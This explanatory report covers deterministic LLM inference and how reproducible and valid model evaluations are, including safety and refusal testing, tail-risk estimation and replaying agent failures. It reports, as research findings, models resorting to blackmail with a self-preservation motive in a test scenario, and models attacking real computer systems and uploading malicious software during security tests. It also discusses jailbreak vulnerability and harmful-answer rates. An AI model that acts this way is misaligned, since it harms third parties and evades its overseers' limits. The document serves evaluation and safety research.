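A deterministic mode keeps the same weights and prompt and mainly changes the order in which the engine adds numbers. There is no obvious reason for this to make right answers more or less common. In Xin and colleagues' GSM8K runs, SGLang's standard and deterministic scores differed by at most 0.4 points.

Switching to another engine can matter far more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models in five engines, with Hugging Face Transformers as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, used greedy decoding, and sent one request at a time so that batching couldn't affect the results. On GSM8K, a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.47% in Transformers but 61.87% in Ollama, an engine for running models locally.

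Most of that 16.6-point gap came from Ollama's prompt handling and repetition penalty, not from rounding. Ollama adds a hidden start-of-text token to the prompt, even when the user tells it to leave the prompt alone. Its repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, which is a problem for worked solutions because they have to repeat the same numbers and symbols. Removing the hidden token raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. These add up to more than the gap, so the two effects must overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same changes added 8.34 and 1.67 points, which together account for its ten-point gap.

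Another engine, LMDeploy, also added the hidden token for the DeepSeek model, and the model's score dropped by about five points. In the four engines that added nothing, the model scored between 78.24% and 78.47%. These defaults did not affect Qwen3 30B, which scored within 0.1 points of its reference in every engine. So once the prompt and settings match, changing the engine changes a GSM8K score about as little as changing the mode does.

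The gaps were wider on GPQA, a test of 198 difficult science questions, where each model's best and worst engines were 3.5 to 8.6 points apart. But based on the sampling noise estimated from Wang's data, scores would vary by about 2.4 points from one random run to the next. The best and worst of six such runs would typically differ by about six points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance.

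Pape and colleagues also switched individual optimisations on and off and found none that consistently raised or lowered scores. Turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by seven questions in Ollama and lowered it by one in llama.cpp. But chance can still change a ranking when two models are close. Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by five questions in Transformers and lost to it by one in LMDeploy.

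An evaluator who wants to test the model as people use it should therefore look at the engine and its defaults before the deterministic mode. Deterministic vLLM is probably a good guide to standard vLLM, but standard vLLM is a poor guide to a service that runs Ollama with a repetition penalty. In safety tests, Pape and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 points between engines. This model was also the most sensitive to Ollama's defaults, so those defaults may explain part of the difference.

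### Faults that exist only in production

A deterministic mode can have the right average and still miss a fault in the service people use. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such faults that degraded its Claude models that August and September.

The first was in the system that assigns requests to servers. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

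A second fault, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs (Google's AI chips), occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai characters in the middle.

The third fault began with a difference in precision. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The compiler, which translates the program for the chip, had converted some calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. Parts of the program then produced different results for which token was most probable, and the program could drop that token. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

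That exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method occasionally gave entirely wrong answers with some batch sizes and model set-ups. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

A deterministic test on a separate server would probably have missed all three faults. It would have bypassed the system that assigned requests and might not have had the wrong TPU setting. It also couldn't have reproduced a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes, because a working deterministic mode has to replace any operation whose results depend on batch size. Existing deterministic modes replace parts of the standard software. For instance, LMSYS gave SGLang's mode a new sampling function, so a test in that mode can't find a bug in the standard sampling function.

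Running the standard mode on a private server doesn't fully answer the objection either, because requests would still bypass the public service's routing. The objection is a reason to test the production service itself. Anthropic reached the same conclusion and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

But the incident also counts against treating unexplained differences as noise. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its own evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

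An average score can easily hide a fault of this kind. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes every affected answer wrong. A model that normally scores 80% would then score about 79.4%. On a 500-question test, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

If the production service were bitwise-deterministic, its operator could send 500 prompts whose correct outputs it already had, and treat any changed bit as a sign of a fault. The chance of hitting at least one affected request would be

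1 − (1 − 0.008)^500

or about 98%. Each prompt would need its own conversation, because Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first. The operator would also need a separate set of reference outputs for each type of chip, and Anthropic uses three. This check is impossible under standard serving, where honest outputs change all the time. The Claude bugs are therefore a good argument against testing only in a special mode, and an equally good one for making production deterministic.

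### What determinism costs

If a deterministic mode were fast enough to serve to everyone, evaluators and users could run the same mode, and the objection would largely disappear. The early versions were too slow for that. Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU and requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42, about 1.6 times the standard time. The team had put little effort into optimising the deterministic version.

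SGLang's deterministic mode was faster, but it still slowed inference by an average of 34% in LMSYS's launch tests with two of the three available attention kernels. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hoped to reduce the slowdown to below 20%.

Xin and colleagues later tested the deterministic modes of both engines on two larger models, each running on four GPUs. They measured latency per output token, the time a request takes divided by the length of its answer in tokens.

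| System | Time relative to standard serving | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, first version | 2.1× | Total time, Qwen3-8B |
| Thinking Machines, better attention kernel | 1.6× | Total time, Qwen3-8B |
| SGLang's mode at launch | 1.24–1.55× | Total time, Qwen3-8B |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes, 2026 | 1.67–10.3× | Latency per token, two larger models |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17× | Latency per token, two larger models |

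The 10.3 figure overstates how much the computation itself slows down. Xin and colleagues set the traffic according to what standard serving could handle. When a slower mode can't keep up with that traffic, requests wait in a growing queue, and their latency includes the wait. In two cases where they reduced the traffic to what each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

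An evaluator running a test overnight cares less about latency than about how many answers the GPUs produce per hour. Xin and colleagues' results for random sampling imply that SGLang's deterministic mode produced about 80% as many tokens per hour as standard serving for a small Llama model on one GPU, and about 65% as many for the two larger models. A test that normally takes 10 hours would take about 12 to 15. The extra time is modest for an evaluator, and less than running the test a second time would take. A company serving millions of users would find the slowdown much harder to accept, since it would need 25% to 55% more GPUs.

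Detent comes much closer to what a large provider might accept. With the small Llama model, its median response time was only 3.5% to 5.1% higher than with standard serving. Detent's results also weaken Gond and colleagues' case for LLM-42, which makes only selected requests deterministic. When Xin and colleagues ran both systems, LLM-42's median latency with 2% of requests deterministic was 15% to 20% higher than Detent's with all of them deterministic. LLM-42 did slightly better at processing long documents in bulk, where its throughput was up to 2.6% higher if no more than a fifth of requests were deterministic.

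Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. At one level of load, one model took more than four times as long on long documents with settings chosen for short chats as it did with the right settings. Retuning takes only 10 to 20 minutes, but it can change the exact bits of the output. A provider whose traffic shifts during the day would have to choose between retuning for speed and keeping outputs bit-identical.

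### DeepSeek's two kernels

DeepSeek went further and built batch invariance into the software for its V4 models from the start. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels meant to make pre-training, later training and inference agree exactly.

Attention was the hardest part. Suppose a GPU has 100 cores that each handle one text at a time, and a batch contains 110 texts. The first 100 texts occupy every core, but the last ten leave 90 cores idle. Standard kernels avoid this waste by splitting texts among several cores, which changes the order in which numbers are added.

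DeepSeek uses two kernels instead. One gives each text to a single core and handles the rounds in which every core is busy. The other handles the last, partly filled round and splits each text among several cores, which pass data to one another through fast shared memory. It adds the numbers in exactly the same order as the first kernel, so a text gets the same bits from either one, and the GPU wastes little time. DeepSeek describes the remaining slowdown from batch-invariant text generation as negligible.

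For matrix multiplication, the company replaced NVIDIA's standard library with its own and, in most cases, stopped splitting long sums among cores. It reports that, after further optimisation, its version matches or beats the usual split method in most major scenarios.

Developers also have a reason to invest in deterministic inference for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores. If the engine that writes the answers rounds differently from the training software, the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and training can fail. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward under standard serving fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps, while a run in which the two matched bit for bit remained stable and reached 0.843. A developer that adopts batch-invariant kernels for training has already done much of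 the engineering needed to serve the public with them.

### Whether commercial services offer it

DeepSeek open-sourced its internal inference engine, DeepInfer, in October 2026. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), the company already uses it to serve its V4.1 Flash model, at 155 trillion tokens a day on a single cluster. Lane (2026), in *The Decoder Only Pours Part Of The Bedrock*, lists batch-invariant inference and deterministic sampling among DeepInfer's features. DeepSeek also released a component that turns API requests into tokens exactly as its own service does, which should help other companies serving its models avoid differences like Ollama's hidden start token.

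A provider can run an engine with these features without promising customers identical bits, and the announcement that Global Times reported contains no such promise. As of December 2026, no major commercial provider appears to make that promise. In June, tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026) reported that none had put batch-invariant inference into its general-purpose service, because providers assume that customers value speed more than repeatability. Coqueret and colleagues concluded in July that exact reproduction is generally impossible through commercial services.

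Tests of these services support that conclusion. *LLM-Testing*, an October 2026 article by the software-testing firm trendig, reports 30 different answers from 100 identical calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at temperature zero with a fixed seed. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Passonneau, Radcliffe and colleagues ran eight tasks ten times on five commercially hosted models, using settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Neither test separates the effect of rounding from the effects of other changes on the provider's side.

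Customers can't turn on the deterministic mode for their own requests. In vLLM, for example, the operator turns it on when starting the server, and it then applies to every request. For now, an evaluator who wants both exactly repeatable outputs and results that describe the public service has to measure how much results from the deterministic mode differ from those of the public service.

### The bridging test

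A bridging test runs the same sample of questions in both modes and reports the difference in scores with its uncertainty. Pape and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark organisers run both a reference implementation and a fast engine where feasible, and report the gap. They also want researchers to publish the score on each question, which makes a paired comparison possible.

Suppose an evaluator runs n questions once in each mode with greedy decoding. Let b be the number that the model gets right only in standard serving, and c the number it gets right only in the deterministic mode. The estimated difference is

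d = (b − c)/n

and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

An approximate 95% interval is d ± 1.96 standard errors. If a model answers 14 of 1,000 questions correctly only in standard serving and 10 only in the deterministic mode, d is 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.6 to +1.4. For a model that scores 80%, comparing the two overall scores without pairing the questions would give an interval more than three times as wide.

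This result makes a difference of more than about 1.4 points between the modes unlikely, but it doesn't prove that they are equivalent. The evaluator should decide before the test how large a difference would matter. If the limit is one point, this interval is too wide and the evaluator needs more questions. An interval of one point either way takes about 1,000 questions if 2.5% of answers flip, and about 7,700 if 20% flip, as might happen with a reasoning model that writes long answers.

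For sampled answers, the evaluator should run each question with several seeds in each mode and compare the success rates question by question. With 500 questions, ten seeds per mode and a model that succeeds about 70% of the time, Wang's estimate of sampling noise gives an interval of about ±1.3 percentage points for the difference between modes. The seeds don't need to match between modes, and in SGLang matching them may not help, because its two modes use different sampling functions.

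The standard half of the test should go through the public service if possible, at several times of day and levels of load. A run on a private server with little traffic would show whether the mode changes the average score, but it would miss faults like Anthropic's routing error. With a closed model, usually only the developer can run both halves, because outsiders can't use a deterministic mode. Even a good bridging test of average scores can miss a fault that affects less than 1% of requests, so the developer needs to monitor the service after the test.

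If the interval lies entirely beyond the chosen limit, the evaluator shouldn't present the deterministic score as describing the public service. The evaluator should first compare the exact tokens that reach the model and the sampling settings, because differences in these caused the largest gaps Pape and colleagues found. If both match, the evaluator should look for a fault in one of the modes. A safety evaluation also needs a bridging test on its own harmful prompts, since batching can change individual refusals without changing a maths score.

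## Rare safety failures and prompts near the refusal boundary

Most of the measurements so far come from maths, coding and science tests, where an answer that changes from right to wrong can be offset by another that changes from wrong to right. In safety tests, changes that offset each other can still matter. If a model starts refusing one dangerous request and stops refusing another, its refusal rate stays the same, but someone now has dangerous instructions. Whether this justifies bit-identical inference depends on how often rounding changes whether a model refuses, and on whether a repeatable answer is any safer.

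### How often batching changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared models' answers to the same prompts in batches of different sizes. All the tests used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause changes. The prompts included both harmful requests and ordinary questions testing knowledge and reasoning. If batching changed the answers to both equally often, the cause would be general instability rather than a weakness specific to refusals.

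The initial screen covered three open models with one to three billion parameters. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels, but scoring errors may explain most of the difference. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes in safety labels and found that only 17 were genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as cases where the model had refused both times in different words. Correcting for these errors reduced the safety rate to about 0.16%, close to the unreviewed capability rate. The corrected figure is rough because only one person reviewed the answers. At that rate, a test of 500 harmful prompts would contain about one genuine change.

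In a larger comparison of 15 models, safety answers didn't generally change more often than capability answers, with 0.94 safety flips for every capability flip. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training didn't predict which models had higher rates. The best predictor was how often batching changed the text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can change only if the text does. Evaluators can still use the rate of text changes to screen models easily, since comparing texts requires no grader.

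In this comparison, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The difference of 78 is about five standard deviations (√240 ≈ 15.5), too large to be chance if the flips were independent. But a few unstable models could have produced it, and so could a biased scorer, since no one reviewed these labels by hand.

Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch matter. The average refusal rate didn't change detectably, but the test could detect only shifts of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the 0.16% rate. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards the unsafe answer. The flips come from three mixes of requests, about ten from each, so if the same prompts flipped in every mix, the evidence is closer to ten observations than to 31. The experiment could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. Kadadekar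 considers the pattern worth monitoring, but not a reason to keep harmful requests in separate batches.

The clearest result comes from rerunning 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the three-model screen. Under standard vLLM, 22 flipped, all of them safety prompts. In vLLM's deterministic mode, which uses batch-invariant kernels, none flipped and none of the text changed. This is strong evidence that rounding caused these flips. Kadadekar chose these 55 prompts because their scores had changed before, so the 40% flip rate doesn't apply to harmful prompts in general. The result also covers only small models on one version of vLLM and one type of GPU.

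Even so, Kadadekar treats batching as a smaller danger than compressing a model's weights, which affected safety much more in related experiments. Kadadekar recommends testing the compressed weights first, then testing refusals at the batch settings used in production.

### A consistent answer can be consistently harmful

Zero flips means that each prompt got the same answer in every batch, but that answer could be the harmful one. Suppose a model refuses a request when it processes the request alone and complies when it processes the same request in a batch of eight. A deterministic mode fixes one order of addition, and with that order the model may comply every time. The test would then record no flips, but every user who sent that prompt would get the harmful answer, whereas only some of them would under standard serving.

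The arithmetic has no built-in bias toward the safe answer. In Kadadekar's rerun, only 15 of the 22 flips went in the same direction as before. A prompt that had changed from refusal to compliance on one machine could change the other way on another. An evaluator who turns on a deterministic mode therefore still has to check which answer it produces.

### Refusals that change with the seed

Random sampling changes refusals far more often than batching does. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of prompts. When only the seed varied, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of prompts at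 temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1.

The least stable prompts were mostly requests whose harmfulness is debatable. For 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable.

Seeds should make no difference at temperature zero, so something else must cause the 7.8%. Larsen identifies two causes, the first of which is numeric noise. This noise probably explains why answers differed even with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

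The second is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave identical answers different labels. Qwen gave the same answer all five times on 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine of those. So of the 81 prompts where Qwen's labels changed at temperature zero, at least nine changed because of the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it alone would cause label changes on about 51. The same calculation for Llama gives only one or two. An evaluator who made the tested model deterministic but left the judge random would still see labels change.

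Larsen suggests separating the two causes with a deterministic judge and certain GPU settings. Those settings don't stop the results from depending on the batch, so a batch-invariant mode would be better.

Larsen also advises evaluators to take more samples as the temperature rises. The target was for a small sample to give the same label as the majority of all runs on more than 97% of prompts. For Llama, this took one answer per prompt with greedy decoding, three at temperature 0.3, and all five seeds at higher temperatures. An evaluator who mixes temperatures needs about ten answers per prompt.

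Agreement with the majority label is a sensible target for measuring how a model usually behaves, but a poor one for finding rare failures. If a model complies with a bomb-making request once in 20 attempts, its majority label is "refuse", and a single answer will match that label 95% of the time. The advice to take one sample under greedy decoding has a similar weakness. Greedy answers are nearly identical, so their agreement doesn't show that the model would rarely say anything else.

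*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior a single greedy answer can miss. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get past refusals. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 random samples at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

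| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer from these errors alone (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The judge probably did better than that, because Olmo's total is only 17.9%. But its error rate could differ between models, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap between one greedy answer and many samples is still far larger than any effect of batching that Kadadekar found.

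### How many answers a clean result needs

Suppose an evaluator replays one seeded answer 1,000 times in a deterministic mode and sees no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard formula for how many independent trials a set of related answers is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number in each group of related answers, and ρ is the correlation within a group. The 1,000 replays form one group of identical answers, so n and m are both 1,000 and ρ is 1. The effective number of trials is 1,000/(1 + 999), or 1.

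After one clean trial, an evaluator can rule out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. If the model fails with probability p, a single answer is clean with probability 1 − p, which is below 5% only when p is above 95%. If the trial used greedy decoding, even this limit doesn't apply to the sampled answers that users receive, because a greedy answer isn't a random draw.

Now suppose the evaluator runs the prompt with 1,000 different seeds and again sees no failures. The chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000, and setting it to 0.05 gives

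p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For a large number n of independent trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A deterministic mode with 1,000 seeds gives the same limit as standard serving, unless the failure rate depends on the serving state.

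A limit of 0.3% still allows up to 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful. The limit also applies only to the prompt tested. If the evaluator instead collected five answers to each of 200 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt would make the 1,000 answers equivalent to about 333 independent trials. The limit on the average failure rate for prompts of that kind would then be about 0.9%. Kaur treats such adjusted limits as approximate.

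In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a few prompts accounted for most of the failures. Models answered each prompt three times and failed about 14.4% of the time. No failures occurred in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model, compared with the roughly 63% (0.856³) expected if failures had been spread evenly.

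Angell and colleagues estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They add a vector to the model's intermediate results that makes harmful answers more likely, then correct for the change. For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one does so once in ten, about 50 of 500 samples from the altered model would be harmful. If each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as one thousandth of a failure, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights. Its estimates usually agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

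It also tested the effect of wording by having another model rewrite each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most effective rewrite. An evaluator searching for failures should therefore vary the wording as well as the seed.

Determinism slows this search slightly, but it would let the evaluator replay any failure it found. At the speeds Xin and colleagues measured for SGLang, the computing time that gives a limit of 0.3% under standard serving would give a limit of 0.38% to 0.46% in deterministic mode.

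### Studying a failure once it appears

Replay is valuable because failures often disappear on a rerun even when nothing has been fixed. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures by teams of AI agents working on web tasks. When they reran the whole task at temperature zero, the same failure recurred only 68.0% of the time. The rate rose to 80.8% when they instead fed the agents their recorded model and tool outputs up to a chosen point and let them continue live from there.

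In the other 19.2% of those runs, the original failure didn't recur even though no one had fixed anything. A developer who had just applied a useless patch might have concluded that it worked. With bitwise-deterministic inference and the same tool results, the failure would recur every time until the developer changed something.

This works only if the deterministic mode was already on when the failure occurred. Researchers running a model themselves can more simply process one request at a time with a fixed seed, which Shah found reproduces a local model's outputs exactly.

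Some fixes can be tested without running the model. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool for testing changes to the program around an agent, such as a new check before it issues a refund. The tool runs the new code and supplies recorded outputs for everything else. In six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results 20 times without calling the model. The tests flagged every version that lacked the necessary check and accepted every corrected one.

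Finding out why a model behaved as it did usually takes more than one replay. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where they sometimes resort to blackmail. The team took 20 blackmail transcripts from each model and had the model continue from each sentence 100 times. Some transcripts contained apparent motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing that idea from the reasoning had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An exact replay of one transcript would have shown the supposed motive followed by blackmail every time.

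Exact replay can also make a model look safer than it is. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. One internal model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. A bit-identical replay would have shown it stopping every time, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. Anthropic concluded that the original decision "may have been a lucky outcome".

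The company used the same approach to test a possible fix on another model, Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Researchers inserted a reminder about which systems were within the scope of the test. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These rates are approximate, partly because another Claude model had to simulate the outside systems' responses. Continuing from a transcript that already contains harmful actions may also make the model more likely to take further harmful actions.

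The same caution applies to fixes tested with exact replay. Suppose a model fails on one seed in 1,000, and a developer rewords its instructions and runs the failing seed again. If the rewording changes an early token, the rest of the answer is close to a new random draw, so the failure will probably disappear even if the new instructions are no better. Replaying the seed with the old instructions confirms that the failure is repeatable, but the developer needs fresh seeds to measure the fix. They would need about 3,000 answers without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen below one in 1,000.

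Testing the fix from a saved point just before the failure can take far fewer runs. If the old model fails in half of its continuations from that point, five clean continuations in a row would have only a 3% chance of occurring if the fix had no effect. That would show that the fix works in this situation, but the developer would still need new prompts and seeds to look for failures elsewhere.

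## What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers who learn that a model refused 497 of 500 harmful requests still know little about whether the figure would repeat. That depends on the inference engine, the decoding settings and the number of runs, and researchers seldom report all three. Pape and colleagues examined 35,000 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found that the authors rarely named the software that ran the model, although about 200 engines and services were available.

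### What official guidance requires

The main official guidelines in the United States and Europe don't require identical outputs. They encourage repeated runs but don't require them, and they place more emphasis on documentation.

The American guideline, AI 800-2 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), appears to exist only as a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft, released in January 2026, as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

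The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Two models can have the same accuracy even though one fails the same tasks every time, which lets its developers work on those tasks, while the other fails different tasks on each run. Evaluators can't distinguish the two models from a single run, or from repeated runs with the same seed in a deterministic mode.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives more detailed advice. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero because of effects such as batching. It advises evaluators to run several trials per question, report uncertainty, and keep full logs of both the tested model and any judge model. They should also record the model version, the provider, any known serving details and the exact version of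 their own code, and compare early results with the developer's published scores to catch a badly configured server. The document covers automated capability tests but not refusal testing, where a single flipped result can matter most.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models to make their evaluations reproducible, which it defines as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Developers can demonstrate this, for example, through an independent reproduction or by giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation. The code lists repeated runs under different conditions as an optional way to show that a result is accurate.

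The code also requires external validity, meaning that results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". One way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from real use. A developer that tests in a deterministic mode but serves the public in standard mode could therefore satisfy both requirements if it explains the difference and has evidence that the results also hold in standard mode.

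The code's definition gives no figure for "consistent". If one run produces 497 refusals and the next 494, a developer could call the results consistent and a critic could disagree. They can avoid the argument only by agreeing on an acceptable margin before the second run.

### Setting a margin for a rerun

Academic guidance covers margins in more detail. Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages (the data and code that authors deposit with a journal) and advise the editors who check them.

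Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose that researchers run the same model and prompt many times and report the average score and its spread. A replication would succeed if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations, even if individual outputs differ. They warn that a steady average can hide changes in a few influential cases, and that a perfectly stable measure can still be wrong.

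A margin of two standard deviations works well only if the original researchers ran the model often enough to measure the spread. About 5% of faithful single reruns would fall outside the margin by chance if it was based on many runs, but about 14% would if it was based on only five, because the estimated spread is so uncertain. The margin also grows with the noise, so a rerun of an unstable set-up can differ more from the original result and still count as a replication.

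Johansen and colleagues propose an alternative called ε-reproducibility, which uses a fixed tolerance of perhaps 1%. Noisy set-ups gain no advantage under this test, but honest ones can fail it. Suppose a model averages 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of two points between runs. A tolerance of 1% allows a difference of 0.8 points, and only about 31% of honest reruns would fall that close to the average. An evaluator should therefore set the margin from the measured spread and report whether a difference of that size would change the conclusion. If it would, the evaluator needs more runs.

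### Which noise the error bar includes

A correct error bar can still mislead readers who don't know what it covers. Pape and colleagues report that Qwen3 4B scored 35.86% ± 0.00 in Hugging Face Transformers on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science test. The ± covers only variation across twelve seeds on those questions, and every run got the same score with greedy decoding and one request at a time. The score is much less certain as an estimate of the model's ability on similar questions, because a sample of 198 gives a standard error of √(0.3586 × 0.6414/198), or 3.4 percentage points.

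In AI 800-3, a statistical report published in February 2026, NIST calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. Extra trials per question can reduce the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy almost to zero, but they cannot reduce the uncertainty in generalised accuracy below the question noise.

An evaluator should say which types of noise an error bar includes (question, sampling or numeric). If all the runs used a deterministic mode with different seeds, a run-to-run error bar includes only sampling noise. Under standard serving, it also includes numeric noise, but only from the serving conditions that occurred during those runs.

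### What different evaluators can report

Any evaluator can state the number of runs and explain the error bar. The count should include discarded and repeated runs, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the published score was the best of several. The table lists the other disclosures, which depend on how much of the system the evaluator controls.

| | Evaluator running open weights | Developer testing its own model | Outsider using a commercial API |
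|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, number format | Internal version, number format, whether it matches the public release | Name requested, name returned, dates; format usually unknown |
| Engine and hardware | Engine version, GPUs, how the model is split among them | The same, in full to a regulator if not to the public | Provider and web endpoint; the rest usually unknown |
| Decoding | All settings, and the seed for each answer | The same | Settings sent; defaults marked unknown if undocumented |
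| Serving state | Deterministic mode, or batch sizes and cache use | The same, plus the traffic level if tested in production | Times of the calls |
| Stored outputs | Answers and judge labels | The same, plus server logs | Raw responses, including errors |
| Difference from the public service | Engine, mode and hidden instructions, where known | Safeguards, request routing, result of a bridging test | Any known difference between the API and the consumer app |

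A report on an open-weight model should identify the exact version of the model's files as well as its name, because the developer can replace the files under the same name. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fixes each model to a commit hash, which identifies one version of the files, and runs it in the number format its developer released. An evaluator who promises exact replay must also record the five items Cankaya lists. Naming the engine may not help for long, since Pape and colleagues found that 44 of the 200 engines had received no code updates in six months. It is safer to archive the software in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

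Developers can find out almost everything in the table about their own models, so readers mainly need to know what a developer chose to leave out. The EU code can give developers a reason to select favourable runs. It lets a developer class a new model as similarly safe to an existing one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Lower scores count as safer because the concern is dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code exempts a model from independent outside evaluation if the developer has shown it to be similarly safe.

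On a small test, numerical noise could determine whether a model qualifies. In Yuan and colleagues' greedy runs, one model solved anywhere from 11 to 16 of the 30 AIME problems. A developer could repeat such a test until the new model scored low enough. The code calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, but outsiders can check this only if the developer discloses every run.

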